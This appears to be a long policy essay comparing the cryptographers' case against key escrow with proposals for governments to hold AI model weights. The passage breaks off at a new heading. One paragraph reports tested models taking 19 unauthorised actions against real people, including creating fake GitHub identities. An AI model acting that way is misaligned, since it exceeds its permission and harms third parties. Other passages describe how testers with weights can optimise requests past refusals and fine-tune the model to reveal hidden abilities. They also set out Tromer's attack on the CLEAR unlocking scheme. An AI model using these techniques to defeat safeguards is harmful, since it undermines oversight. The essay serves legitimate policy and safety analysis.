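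The bank's arrangement avoids most of the dangers that cryptographers see in government access. The bank owns the files and wants the spare keys for its own purposes. Its employees can know that the keys exist, and the bank can take its time releasing one. It also answers mainly to one country's courts.

In 1998 the cryptographers left policymakers to weigh what the police would gain, and put the burden of proof on the supporters of escrow. In a July 2015 report, Abelson and colleagues called the benefits to the police "at best minor and tactical". That is a judgement about policing rather than cryptography, and they left it out when they published the report as a journal article later that year.

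The cryptographers had no detailed proposal to examine in 2015. James Comey, then director of the FBI, had asked in a speech for a "front door" with clear legal rules, and David Cameron, the British prime minister, had said that the government should be able to read any form of communication if it had a warrant. The cryptographers therefore worked out what the police probably wanted, asked officials to correct them, and published a long list of questions that any real design would have to answer. They advised legislators to reject exceptional access until someone produced such a design.

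The cryptographers gave good evidence that nobody knew a safe design at this scale, which is a weaker claim than that no safe design is possible. In 1998 they reported that most escrow proposals up to then, including the NSA's, had turned out to have weaknesses, and in 2015 that every open proposal they had known of in the 1990s had serious flaws. When Blaze summed up the first report for Nextgov, he called such systems "extraordinarily hard" to design, build and operate safely, which does not mean impossible. This evidence describes the state of engineering at a certain date, and a better design could overturn the conclusion.

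The cryptographers did not prove that a safe design is impossible, though they sometimes wrote as if they had. In 2015, for example, they stated that the police could not be given guaranteed access without a serious risk that criminals would get it too. A weaker claim does hold for every design. A system with government access is less secure than the same system without it, because there is another secret to steal and more people to trust. That claim leaves open how much security users lose. The London bank loses some by keeping spare keys, but accepts the loss because it is small and the bank needs to be able to read its own files.

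## The case for lawful access and the designs proposed to make it safe

Even if every government key makes users somewhat less secure, what the police can do with the key may be worth that loss. Officials have argued this since Clipper, and from about 2018 several engineers tried to reduce the loss.

### Warrants that nobody can carry out

Comey (2014), then director of the FBI, complained in his speech *Going Dark* that his agents could not carry out some court orders. A judge might authorise them to intercept a suspect's messages, but the order could be "nothing more than a piece of paper" because the company had no way to intercept them. Apple had just announced that iPhones would encrypt their contents by default, in a way that Apple could not undo, and Google planned the same for Android.

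Comey said agents could not always intercept "data in motion", such as calls and live chats, or read "data at rest", meaning whatever a device has stored. He blamed the first problem partly on the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, which makes telephone and broadband companies build wiretapping into their networks but doesn't cover most newer messaging services. He wanted Congress to hold all these companies and services to one standard. He said the FBI was struggling to use the authority it already had to intercept communications and was not asking for wider authority.

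He also went through the alternatives critics usually suggest. Records of who contacted whom leave out what they said. Backups on a company's servers are often incomplete, and people with something to hide can turn them off. Guessing the passcode may fail because some phones erase their keys after too many wrong attempts. A court could perhaps order the suspect to reveal it, but a man facing thirty years for child pornography would probably prefer thirty days in jail for contempt.

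The police had got into the phones in every case Comey described, as he acknowledged. In Los Angeles, text messages between two parents proved that the mother had killed their two-year-old daughter. In Kansas, a deleted video recovered from a phone cleared several teenagers of rape. These cases show how much evidence phones contain, but not how often encryption keeps it from a court.

Comey said he wanted a "front door" rather than a "back door" that hackers could find. Companies would design this access into their products from the start instead of patching it in later, and its use would be governed by court orders and clear rules. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union answered, in WTOP's *FBI director warns against cellphone encryption* (2014), that either kind of door would also let in foreign governments and criminals. Designing access early probably produces fewer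 mistakes than adding it late, but legal rules would not stop someone with a stolen key from using it without a court order.

Part of Comey's case did not depend on the number of crimes involved. He compared an encrypted phone to a closet that nobody could open, even with a warrant, and thought a country under the rule of law should not let the market create one. *Moving the Encryption Policy Conversation Forward* (2019), by a Carnegie Endowment working group that included a former FBI general counsel, gave a partial answer. People have always been able to destroy information, and the police could never obtain much of what people said and did. A warrant has given the police permission to search without guaranteeing that they would find anything.

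### How much risk for how many crimes?

William Barr, the US attorney general, argued in a July 2019 speech that solving more crimes would justify some added risk, which Comey had never quite said. Barr compared two worlds. In the first, products protect consumers against 99% of cyber threats and the police get 80% of the access they want. In the second, protection rises to 99.5% and the police get no access. Barr thought the first was clearly the better choice.

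His percentages were illustrations, and they can support the opposite conclusion. Of 10,000 attacks by criminals, 50 would succeed at the higher level of protection and 100 at the lower, so giving the police access would double the number of successful attacks. This comparison also treats all attacks as equal, although one of the extra 50 might be the theft of a key that opens millions of phones.

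Nobody has real numbers to replace Barr's. A committee of the US National Academies tried to organise the question in *Decrypting the Encryption Debate* (2018). It accepted both sides' basic claims, that adding government access necessarily weakens security to some degree and that leaving it out necessarily hampers investigations to some degree. The committee recommended no policy but offered eight questions to ask of any proposal, including whether it would give the police what they need at the necessary scale and speed, how it would affect security and human rights, who would pay, and how other countries would respond. It also warned that policymakers would have to answer with poor data, since the extra risk is hard to quantify and nobody knows how many criminals would switch to products without government access.

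Switching would not be difficult. The National Academies committee explained that a criminal could install an app that encrypts its own files, which would stay locked even after the police opened the phone. He could also split a file between two devices so that neither part revealed anything alone. Governments could try to prevent this by certifying every program on every device, but the committee thought that would be extremely expensive and intrusive. It concluded that a rule meant to defeat skilled opponents was impractical.

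That weakens the officials' case less than it seems to. Most people, presumably including many criminals, keep their phones' default settings. The committee pointed out that a clever person can also hide a physical object from almost any search, and nobody proposes to abolish searches for that reason. The benefit of access would come from ordinary and careless offenders. Terrorists and foreign spies, who feature heavily in the officials' speeches, are among the people most likely to avoid it.

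The police can also break into a device through an existing flaw, which the committee called "lawful hacking" and which requires no new access feature. In 2016 the FBI asked a court to make Apple write software to help open the iPhone of a dead attacker in San Bernardino, California, then dropped the request when someone else found a way in. Hacking does not change the encryption on other phones, but it gives governments a reason to keep quiet about flaws that the maker could repair. It can also be slow and costly, and a small police department may not be able to afford it for every phone.

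### Phones in custody and messages in transit

The Carnegie Endowment working group thought the debate had stalled partly because both sides treated encryption as a single issue. It recommended considering data on seized phones separately from messages in transit.

The group found no approach that seemed reasonably promising for messages in transit, and advised governments not to pursue one for now. Its main reason was that recording or escrowing session keys would end forward secrecy and create a massive target for criminals and foreign spies.

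A seized phone is a different problem because the data are already in one place and the police have the device. The group imagined a suspected money launderer who refuses to give her passcode. A key that opens only her phone could be stored inside it, and investigators would extract the key after getting a warrant. If only someone holding a phone could reach its key, a thief would have to collect phones one at a time instead of stealing keys from a central store.

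The group left out laptops because their owners can alter the software too easily. It also set aside sending a suspect's phone a software update that lets the police in. If people suspected that an update might be a police tool, some would stop installing updates, which repair security flaws.

The members did not endorse a design or agree on whether the law should require one, but their recommendation still matters because of who they were. A former deputy director of the NSA joined in advising against new access to messages in transit, half of what Comey had asked for. Ronald Rivest and Susan Landau, two of the cryptographers who signed *Keys under doormats*, joined in calling access to seized phones worth discussing.

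### CLEAR: a vault at the phone company

The best-known design for seized phones came from Ray Ozzie, formerly Microsoft's chief software architect. Its goal, according to a Wired article quoted in Dark Reading's *Risky Business*, was to give the police access "without significantly increasing security risks" for everyone else. Ozzie called it CLEAR. It works roughly like this:

1. The phone encrypts its owner's passcode with the manufacturer's public key and stores the result.
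2. An investigator who has the phone and a warrant makes it display the encrypted passcode on its screen.
3. The investigator sends that code and the warrant to the manufacturer.
4. The manufacturer checks the request, decrypts the passcode with a private key that it keeps in a vault, and sends the passcode back.
5. The phone opens and permanently freezes, so nobody can change its contents or go on using it.

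A thief who stole the vault key could use it only on phones he physically had. The freeze also protects users a little, because an owner whose phone stops working knows something has happened to it.

Ozzie argued that manufacturers already guard keys as dangerous as CLEAR's. Before a phone installs an update, it checks an electronic signature made with the manufacturer's secret key, and anyone who stole that key could sign malicious software. If companies can protect signing keys, they can presumably protect CLEAR's key too.

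Critics answered that companies would use the two kinds of key differently. A few trusted people sign updates, on a planned schedule. The National Academies committee thought police might ask American vendors to unlock tens of thousands of phones a year. A manufacturer that received 10,000 of those requests would handle about forty every working day, which would require more staff and give careless or dishonest employees more chances to cause harm. A thief would also find a stolen update key less convenient, because he would still have to write malicious software that works on the target's phone. With a stolen unlocking key, he would need only a few minutes with the phone, at a border crossing or outside a secure meeting room.

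Tromer (2018), in *Eran Tromer's Attack on Ray Ozzie's CLEAR Protocol*, found a way to exploit CLEAR without stealing any key. The attack works because the police have to trust phones they get from criminals. Suppose a criminal has stolen Anna's phone and can't unlock it. He makes it display its encrypted passcode, then builds a fake phone that displays the same encrypted passcode and contains a hidden radio. He lets the police seize the fake. They get a warrant for what they believe is his phone, obtain Anna's passcode from the manufacturer and type it into the fake, which sends it to him by radio.

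The trick opens only one phone and takes considerable effort, so it would not expose the public at large. Checks on the seized phone's hardware might also detect the fake. But the trick shows that a secure vault is not enough, because the manufacturer would release passcodes at the request of thousands of police officers, who may themselves have been deceived. *Analysis of the CLEAR Protocol per the National Academies' Framework* (Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues, 2018) assessed the scheme using the committee's eight questions and also found it inadequate.

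### Savage's proposal: waiting with the phone in hand

Stefan Savage, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, took more care to prevent secret and large-scale use. In his 2018 paper, *Lawful Device Access without Mass Surveillance Risk*, the phone saves its passcode in hardware that its processor can write to but can't read, so a hacker who takes over the phone remotely can't get the passcode. An investigator has to physically connect equipment to the phone. The hardware then imposes a delay, perhaps of days, and the investigator needs an authorisation from the manufacturer that works only on that phone. Afterwards the phone carries a mark showing that someone has used the feature.

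The delay is meant to stop people who borrow a phone secretly. A spy who takes Ben's phone from his hotel room during dinner has two hours to return it, and Ben would notice if it were missing for three days. Police who have arrested Ben can usually wait that long.

But investigators can't always wait. Comey had complained that even phone records were hard to obtain when lives were at stake, and a delay of days would make Savage's feature useless in a kidnapping. The delay also doesn't stop a government that seizes phones openly. The National Academies committee saw one advantage in storing the key in a phone's hardware, which is that using it requires physical custody of the phone. It thought the approach otherwise raised the same risks and complexities as other kinds of escrow.

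Savage could fairly reply that he was trying to prevent mass surveillance, and that no safeguard stops every misuse. The Carnegie Endowment group called his principles a good but incomplete start. It adapted three of them and added others, such as safeguards against worsening unequal policing.

### The silent participant

In November 2018, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, proposed a way to give police access to messages in transit. Most messaging apps encrypt messages "end to end", which means that only the phones in a conversation have the keys. When Anna messages Ben, her phone normally learns from the app company's server which phones belong to the conversation. The company could secretly add a phone operated by the police, and Anna's phone would then encrypt her messages for both Ben and the police.

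Levy and Robinson thought this no more intrusive than the clips that police once attached to telephone wires. It has two advantages over escrow. Nobody stores a key that opens old messages, so everything Anna and Ben wrote before the police joined keeps its forward secrecy. The company also has to act against a particular account, which makes it harder to listen to everyone.

Apps tell users when somebody joins a conversation, and some let them check whose keys are in use, so the company would have to make the app hide the listener. In an open letter in May 2019, 47 companies, organisations and experts, including Apple, Google and WhatsApp, objected that this would undermine the way users know whom they are talking to. Every copy of the app would need the ability to hide a listener from its user, and a hacker or dishonest employee who controlled the server could use that ability too. Levy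 answered that the proposal was hypothetical and had always been a starting point for discussion.

The objection is serious, but the harm differs from that of a stolen escrow key. An intruder who could add silent participants could read new messages until someone discovered the intrusion, but could not read earlier ones.

### Searching the phone before encryption

Governments have more recently taken an interest in finding illegal material before the phone encrypts it, and Computer Weekly's *Privacy will be under unprecedented attack in 2026* (2026) describes this as the solution they are settling on. In the usual form, called client-side scanning, software on the phone reduces each photograph to a short number and compares it with numbers made from known images of child abuse. The method allows for small changes, so cropping or resizing a picture may not disguise it. The phone or the service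 reports any match.

In August 2021 Apple announced a system of this kind for photos that users upload to iCloud, its storage service. Many of the cryptographers who had written *Keys under doormats* responded that October with *Bugs in Our Pockets*. The paper argued that scanning leaves encryption intact but defeats much of its purpose, because the search happens on everyone's phone without a warrant. A government could add political images to the list of forbidden ones, and users would have no good way of knowing. Criminals could alter pictures to avoid a match, and others could create innocent-looking pictures that trigger one.

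If people send a billion pictures a day and the software wrongly flags one in a million, it will flag a thousand innocent pictures every day. Apple's design required multiple matches before anyone looked at an account, which made a mistaken report much less likely, but the company dropped the scanning plan in December 2022. Levy and Robinson still argued that year that safe versions were possible in many situations, with independent child-protection groups controlling the list.

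A better matching method could reduce the errors, but it would do little to address the concern about who controls the list, the part of the cryptographers' argument that depends least on technology. Scanning also provides almost none of what Comey wanted, because it searches everyone's pictures for particular material and can't be used to read one suspect's messages under a warrant.

### What the narrow designs solve

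The designs for seized phones answer several of the objections in *Keys under doormats*. A spy who stole a manufacturer's unlocking key could not use it to decrypt messages he had recorded from a million users. He would have to obtain each phone, and would find there only what the owner had not deleted. The loss would be much smaller than if he had stolen an escrow agent's key.

Slower access also helps. If the police can wait three days, the manufacturer has time to use offline storage and carry out careful checks, which a two-hour deadline made difficult.

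Under these designs, the police can't listen live, and they can't act in secret because a suspect knows when officers have taken his phone. They may also arrive too late in an emergency. These limits make the designs safer, so officials who later removed them to help with urgent cases would bring back much of the original danger.

Some objections remain. The access feature has to work correctly on billions of devices, and few people could check that it does. According to Dark Reading's critique of CLEAR, only Apple, well-resourced states and firms that sell ways to break into phones could test it. The National Academies committee thought a small company would have to build in access before it was large enough for the law to apply, so it would bear the cost early.

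Requiring physical possession of the phone hardly changes the question of which governments get access. The requirement protects well against a hacker in another country, but poorly against the government of the country where the phone is. A border guard can take a traveller's phone, and a repressive government can arrest a journalist and demand that the manufacturer unlock hers. The Carnegie group included both situations in its tests for any proposal, and did not claim that any design had passed.

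### Britain's order to Apple

Recent disputes have mostly been about laws that leave the engineering to companies. Britain's Investigatory Powers Act of 2016 lets ministers serve a company with a "technical capability notice", an order to maintain some means of access. In early 2025 the press reported that the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, had served one on Apple over Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts most of a user's iCloud files so that Apple can't read them. According to Computer Weekly's *Court rejects Home Office bid for blanket secrecy in hearings*, the order required Apple to extend existing police access to those files.

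That was very different from the seized phone the Carnegie group considered. The files were at rest, but they were on Apple's servers, where they could be reached without holding a particular device. The order also reportedly covered users outside Britain, and American politicians, including President Trump, objected.

Apple withdrew the setting from British users in February 2025 and challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance. Apple said it had never built a master key and never would. British users kept ordinary iCloud storage, and Apple can comply with warrants for that data because it holds most of the keys. The government got part of the access it wanted without Apple building anything, and British users lost protection that users elsewhere still have.

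In August 2025 the US director of national intelligence said that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. Two months later the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order, limited to British users' data. The narrower order addresses the complaint that one country was deciding for all the others, but it does little for British users' security, because Apple would still need some way to decrypt their files.

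The Home Office had tried to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April 2025. TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple's encryption backdoor order* reported in November 2026 that the tribunal had also ruled that the government must confirm it served Apple with a notice, though it may withhold some details. The ruling did not cancel the order. Advanced Data Protection remains unavailable in Britain, and the tribunal expects to hold a final hearing in 2027.

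### The European Union steps back from scanning orders

The European Commission published a plan for police access to data in June 2025. Observador's *Comissão Europeia propõe roteiro para acesso de dados digitais de criminalidade* (2025) reports that the Commission said 85% of criminal investigations now depend on electronic evidence, and that it listed decryption among six areas for work. Critics saw this as a threat to WhatsApp. According to Security.nl's *Minister*, the Dutch justice minister replied in 2026 that the Commission's strategy meant cooperation on tools for opening seized phones, and that the Commission was still studying whether targeted access to other encrypted information was feasible. On his account, at least the work on seized phones stays close to the Carnegie group's advice.

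The European Union has also retreated on scanning private messages. In 2022 the Commission proposed letting authorities order messaging services, including encrypted ones, to look for child abuse material. Governments considered scanning messages on users' phones with the users' consent, but could not agree. In October 2025 Denmark, then chairing the negotiations, proposed dropping compulsory orders, according to Mondaq's *Chat Control*.

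That left a temporary law that lets companies scan voluntarily. It expired in April 2026. In July, more members of the European Parliament voted to reject its renewal than to keep it, but they fell short of the 361 votes needed to reject it, according to IBTimes UK's *EU Backs Chat Control Extension*. The law therefore returned, with an amendment excluding end-to-end encrypted messages. It now runs until 2028, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026), while negotiations on a permanent law continue.

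### Canada's "systemic vulnerability" clause

Canada's government has tried to write the cryptographers' objection into Bill C-22, which it introduced in March 2026 after an earlier, broader bill failed to win support. The new version limits what the police can demand without a judge, according to Mondaq's *Bill C-22*. The bill's second part would let the government require "core providers", which later regulations would name, to build and maintain the technical means to extract information for the police. A minister could impose the same duties on almost any other online service if the Intelligence Commissioner, an independent official, approved.

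Under Canada's Bill C-22, a company would not have to comply with a regulation if doing so meant introducing a "systemic vulnerability". The bill defines this as a weakness in a service's electronic protections that creates "a substantial risk" of access by someone with no right to the information (quoted in Geist, 2026, *Could Bill C-22 Make Canadians Less Safe?*). Geist, a Canadian law professor, finds this definition too vague, and the bill leaves further details to regulation.

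The clause turns the technical dispute into a legal one without settling it, because its effect depends almost entirely on the word "substantial". *Keys under doormats* probably implies that any general means of decrypting messages creates a substantial risk, so the clause would exempt every end-to-end encrypted service. An official who thinks a company can guard a key well would conclude the opposite.

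The Canadian government insists that the bill permits no back doors. In Gulf News' *Canada pushing controversial bill on personal data access*, a ministry spokesman said the bill provides a "safe bridge", meaning that companies send data out and no outsider comes in to take it. He also said that Canada was the only G7 member without a lawful access law. This arrangement makes sense for data that a company can already read, but Signal, a messaging service that cannot read its users' messages, would first have to redesign its product. *The Lawful Access Two-Headed Surveillance Monster* (Geist, 2026) reports that Signal has said it would leave Canada instead. The chairs of two US House committees also warned Ottawa that the bill threatened American national security. US telephone networks, which the 1994 law requires to be ready for wiretaps, had suffered a serious breach in 2024.

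The House of Commons passed the bill, and the Senate sent it to committee on 22 October 2026, according to Western Standard's *Justice Centre warns Bill C-22 threatens Canadians' online privacy*. The version before the Senate would generally forbid companies to disclose the orders they receive, so the public might never learn how the government interprets "substantial".

The Senate committee amended Bill C-22 in late November. According to an industry association cited in *Senate committee amends Liberal lawful access bill C-22 to strengthen privacy safeguards*, a Canadian Press report carried by Head Topics, one change explicitly recognises the danger of weakening encryption. Another would set up a way for the minister to consult technical experts before completing the regulations. The full Senate still had to vote on the amended bill, and the Commons could then reject the changes.

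## Government access to AI models today and the case for holding weights

Governments use lawful-access laws to ask companies for readable data. Those that deal with AI companies have mostly asked to use and test models, which official documents tend to call "access" without explaining where the weights are stored. The term can describe both a tester who logs in with a password and a laboratory that keeps the weights on its own disks, but only the laboratory has a copy of the weights that a spy could steal.

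| Arrangement | Form | What the public record shows about the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Sandia's ChatGPT for office work | Hosted access | They stay with the companies |
| US testing agreements with developers | Probably hosted access | Not stated |
| US pre-release review, 2026 | Unclear | Not stated |
| Pentagon agreements for classified systems | Unclear, and may vary by company | Not stated |
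| OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos | Working copy | OpenAI brought them to the laboratory |
| Evaluations under the EU's AI Act | Hosted access, on the likeliest reading | The law mentions source code but not weights |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill in the US Senate | Working copy, if officials asked for one | The bill lists weights among the things officials could request |

### Testing before release

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tests new models for national security risks. The Biden administration had arranged voluntary testing with OpenAI and Anthropic. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026), though officials could not block a release.

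Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the companies would supply models with their safeguards reduced or switched off. If a tester asks a model to write a program that breaks into a hospital's computers and the model refuses, the tester learns that the safeguards worked against that request. The tester doesn't learn whether the model could have written the program, and a criminal who found a way around the refusal would find out first.

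A developer can remove safeguards for a tester without sharing the model's weights. Some safeguards are separate programs, called classifiers, that check requests and answers, and the developer can switch them off for the tester's account. Other safeguards come from the model's training, and the developer can give the tester access to a version with less of that training.

Britain's AI Security Institute switched off key classifiers and gave the models internet access when it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The institute counted 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, including the creation of fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub. It said these came from a few connected behaviours. A government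 can evidently run demanding and even risky tests under existing arrangements with developers.

Neither Engadget nor the Washington Examiner reports whether CAISI receives weights. Hosted access is more likely, because it would be enough for the tests they describe, but the agreements could also allow a transfer of weights.

### Thirty days before release

In May 2026 the White House was drafting an order that would have asked developers to share models at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed a milder version, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The director of the NSA decides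 which models qualify, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

The word "weights" does not appear in the order. Developers would provide "access", with protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and "insider-risk". Protection against insiders would matter most if officials could copy the weights, but it also makes sense if they can only use an unreleased model. Under another part of the order, officials are to help rural hospitals and community banks get access to the same class of models. Developers are unlikely to send a rural hospital the weights of an unreleased model, so "access" in the order probably means use. This is an inference from the wording, and an agency could read the word more broadly.

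Officials went through the resulting framework with companies at the White House on 4 August but decided not to publish it, so public knowledge of it comes mostly from unnamed people. According to a second *Scoop* by Axios (2026), the framework covers only closed models (those whose developers keep the weights secret) that have "state-of-the-art" abilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30 days, the models would be stored in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models".

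Nolan took this to mean that a company's staff would have limited use of their model during the review. If so, the high-security environment could be the developer's building with most of its staff shut out, which would be hosted access. It could also be a government computer centre holding a second copy. The published accounts are consistent with either, and do not explain what would happen to a government copy after the 30-day review.

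Conner (2026) noted in the legal publication Lawfare that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October (*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, had already criticised the June order for setting up a new kind of access "without any public account of what that access actually involves".

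The government was more open about Clipper, because it published the standard and named the agencies that would hold the keys. Under the AI framework, several officials rather than one agency will run the reviews, and the public does not know which of them, if any, would be responsible for a file.

De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable, but wants clearer rules. She points out that export controls on encryption used published key lengths, so companies could work out their obligations while officials kept their assessment methods secret. She proposes publishing a similar threshold for AI. Developers could then tell whether their models were covered, but the government would have to disclose separately whether it had taken a copy.

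### How voluntary is the access?

On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality that quickly, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

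OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that after these events the programme is voluntary "in name only". The centre persistently criticises the administration, but OpenAI itself announced that it was acting on a government request. According to Nolan, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours lighter regulation, also told reporters that the framework was de facto licensing.

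A company under this kind of pressure would find it hard to refuse a request for its weights, though none of these accounts reports such a request. The government restricted Fable 5 and delayed GPT-5.6 by instructing the companies. It did not need a copy of either model, which weakens one possible reason for requesting weights.

### Models on classified networks

Los Alamos has o3 on its own supercomputer, which is the clearest public example of weights going to a government site, but many of the terms are unknown. The laboratory's administrators may be able to copy the file freely, or OpenAI may have encrypted it so that they can run the model but not extract the weights. OpenAI may or may not have the right to take the copy back. These details affect how useful the copy would be to a dishonest employee, but under any of these terms it is on a government machine.

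The Pentagon's agreements with Google, Nvidia and other companies are harder to classify. The Washington Examiner reported that Anthropic's Claude was the only AI tool allowed in classified settings before these agreements. That may be true of the Pentagon's own systems, but it can't be true of the whole government, because o3 was already on the Los Alamos network in August 2025.

Claude's use on classified systems shows that the government does not need to hold a model's weights to use it for secret work. In November 2024 Anthropic and Palantir, a software company with many military customers, announced that defence and intelligence agencies would use Claude in a secure environment that Palantir operated on Amazon's cloud. Contractors with security clearances presumably held the weights. Some of the newer agreements may work this way too. Government custody hardly matters for models whose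 weights are published, including many of Nvidia's, because the Pentagon can download them like anyone else.

### What the law could require

The American programmes depend on agreements and pressure, while the European Union has a published legal power. Article 92 of its AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a general-purpose model when the developer's documents don't show whether the developer has obeyed the law, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union. The Commission can bring in independent experts and request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

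An API lets a program send requests to a model on the developer's servers, so the first option in Article 92 is a form of hosted access. Source code is the software used to train or run a model. It is separate from the weights, which the article doesn't mention. A determined official might argue that "further appropriate technical means" includes a copy of the weights, and a developer would surely contest this. RUSI contrasts these published powers with the secret American threshold, but also reports that companies are reluctant to give the Commission's AI Office access because it is a regulator.

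A US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, is more explicit. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would have the Department of Energy run a programme to test models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers would have to provide whatever the programme requested and needed, and the bill lists "model weights or other adjustable parameters" as an example. Anyone who deployed a model without complying would face a penalty of at least $1 million a day.

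The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let the Energy Department ask for weights, though officials could choose to test on the developer's machines instead. The department is well suited to this work because it runs the nuclear weapons laboratories and already has classified supercomputers. But the clause that lists weights has no rules for storing or returning them. Participation would also be compulsory, unlike with the Clipper chip.

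The software business already uses a form of deposit, though none of the arrangements above is a sealed copy. A company that depends on a small supplier's program may ask the supplier to leave its source code with a neutral agent, who releases the code if the supplier goes bankrupt. The deposit serves the customer, and the supplier agrees to it to make the sale. A government could put a similar condition in a contract to buy an AI model. Model locking aims to prevent unapproved use, whereas a customer's deposit keeps a product available.

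### Testing that the developer can't shape

One advantage of holding a model's weights, rather than only having an account, is that a government could test the model better. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who can only send requests and read answers may miss serious faults.

A tester with only an account has to try one wording after another to get past a model's refusals. With the weights, she can calculate how small changes to a request alter the probability of a forbidden answer, and keep making the ones that raise it. She can also train the model on a few hundred examples to find out whether it has an ability that ordinary questions did not reveal. A thief could do the same with stolen weights, so these tests give a better idea of what a theft would make possible.

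Holding a working copy also lets the government test a model independently of the company. A physicist at a weapons laboratory who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a nuclear device may have questions that are themselves secret. Under an ordinary hosting arrangement, those questions go to the company's servers. The company could also learn what the government tests for and train its next model to do well on those questions, perhaps without intending to cheat. With a working copy, the physicist can keep both her questions and the model's answers from the company.

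Casper and colleagues discussed ways to give auditors deeper access while limiting leaks, including secure facilities where auditors work under supervision. They did not conclude that auditors must take the weights away. A cleared facility run by a contractor might also hide the physicist's questions from the developer. In either kind of facility, the government would have to trust someone else's computers, unless it ran the model on its own.

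A copy of the weights would not settle every doubt about a test. The government could compare its copy with the model the company later offers to customers only if someone could inspect the company's servers. RUSI also notes that a model's performance depends heavily on the tools around it and the skill of its users. Officials who had the weights but lacked the developer's tools might underestimate what the model could do. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill partly addresses this problem because its list also covers the model's code and other parts needed to run it.

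### Work on networks cut off from the internet

A computer with no connection to the internet can't send questions to a developer's servers, so the model has to run inside the closed network. This is probably the least controversial reason for the government to have a copy, and Los Alamos has already acted on it. Researchers there can use o3 without sending secret data to OpenAI's commercial service.

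Custody also lets the government adapt a model to classified data, which *The End of the Foundation Model Era* recommends. A weapons laboratory might, for example, train a model further on decades of secret test results. Anyone who questioned the model skilfully could then extract some of those results, so the laboratory could not safely give the new weights back to the company. In that case the government would want custody to protect its own secrets as well as the developer's.

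The case for holding weights is much stronger for some uses than others. A clerk at Sandia who wants help with an unclassified report can use the hosted service. Even secret work can go to a cleared contractor, as it did with Claude, if the agency accepts that another organisation's staff will look after the machines. An agency that won't accept this needs its own copy of the weights.

### If the company fails or withdraws

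A hosted model can disappear if its developer goes bankrupt, loses its computers or stops the service, which is partly why *The End of the Foundation Model Era* argues that governments should have their own weights. A government that used a model every day to find flaws in power station software, for instance, could continue with its own copy.

After the suspension of Fable 5, RUSI concluded that users in allied countries can lose an advanced model overnight if Washington wishes. A copy of the weights in London or Paris could have kept working through the nineteen-day suspension. But Washington had just decided that foreigners should not use the model, so it was unlikely to have let Anthropic send them the weights. The governments with the most reason to want protection from an American decision are therefore among the least likely to get a copy.

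Some governments have sought independence in other ways. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, a published model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and British defence companies have announced a plan to design a domestic model. Nobody can withdraw published weights from a country that has already downloaded them, and the country doesn't need to keep them secret. A government that relied on these alternatives would have to accept a less capable model than the best closed one, though RUSI thinks the gap has narrowed sharply.

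For the United States, the more likely danger is a dispute with a supplier. Engadget reports that Anthropic insisted on safeguards against the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon responded by seeking to label the company a supply-chain risk. If the Pentagon had a working copy of the model and the right to use it freely, it would not need the company's consent. Officials may see this as continuity of service, but people who value the company's limits would see it as the main reason to refuse the government a copy.

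Bankruptcy is a fairly weak reason for a government to hold weights. The weights of a good model would be among a failed company's most valuable assets, so creditors would probably sell them rather than delete them, and the buyer could restart the service. A sealed copy would help if the sale took months or if saboteurs had destroyed the company's own files. The copy would also need regular replacement. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and launched Fable 5 in June, so a vault updated once a year could soon contain an old model.

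### Better guards

The state may also protect weights better than a company can. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that private firms alone could not defend the most advanced AI against foreign intelligence services. The US government can investigate employees' backgrounds, imprison people who leak secrets, use buildings designed for secret work and draw on the NSA's knowledge of how other states attack.

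A start-up would struggle to match these advantages. But Aschenbrenner expected the government to become deeply involved in developing the most powerful AI, with researchers moving to secure sites. His argument supports putting all copies of the weights under stronger protection. If the government only adds a well-guarded copy of its own, the developer still needs a copy to serve customers, and a spy can still try to steal that one.

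## Does the argument carry over? The case for and the case against

The cryptographers objected to extra copies of keys, and even a well-guarded government copy of a model's weights is an extra copy. Several writers have compared the encryption dispute with recent disputes over AI, but most of them focus on the pressure governments put on technology companies, not on whether a government should hold a copy of the weights.

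### What writers have compared

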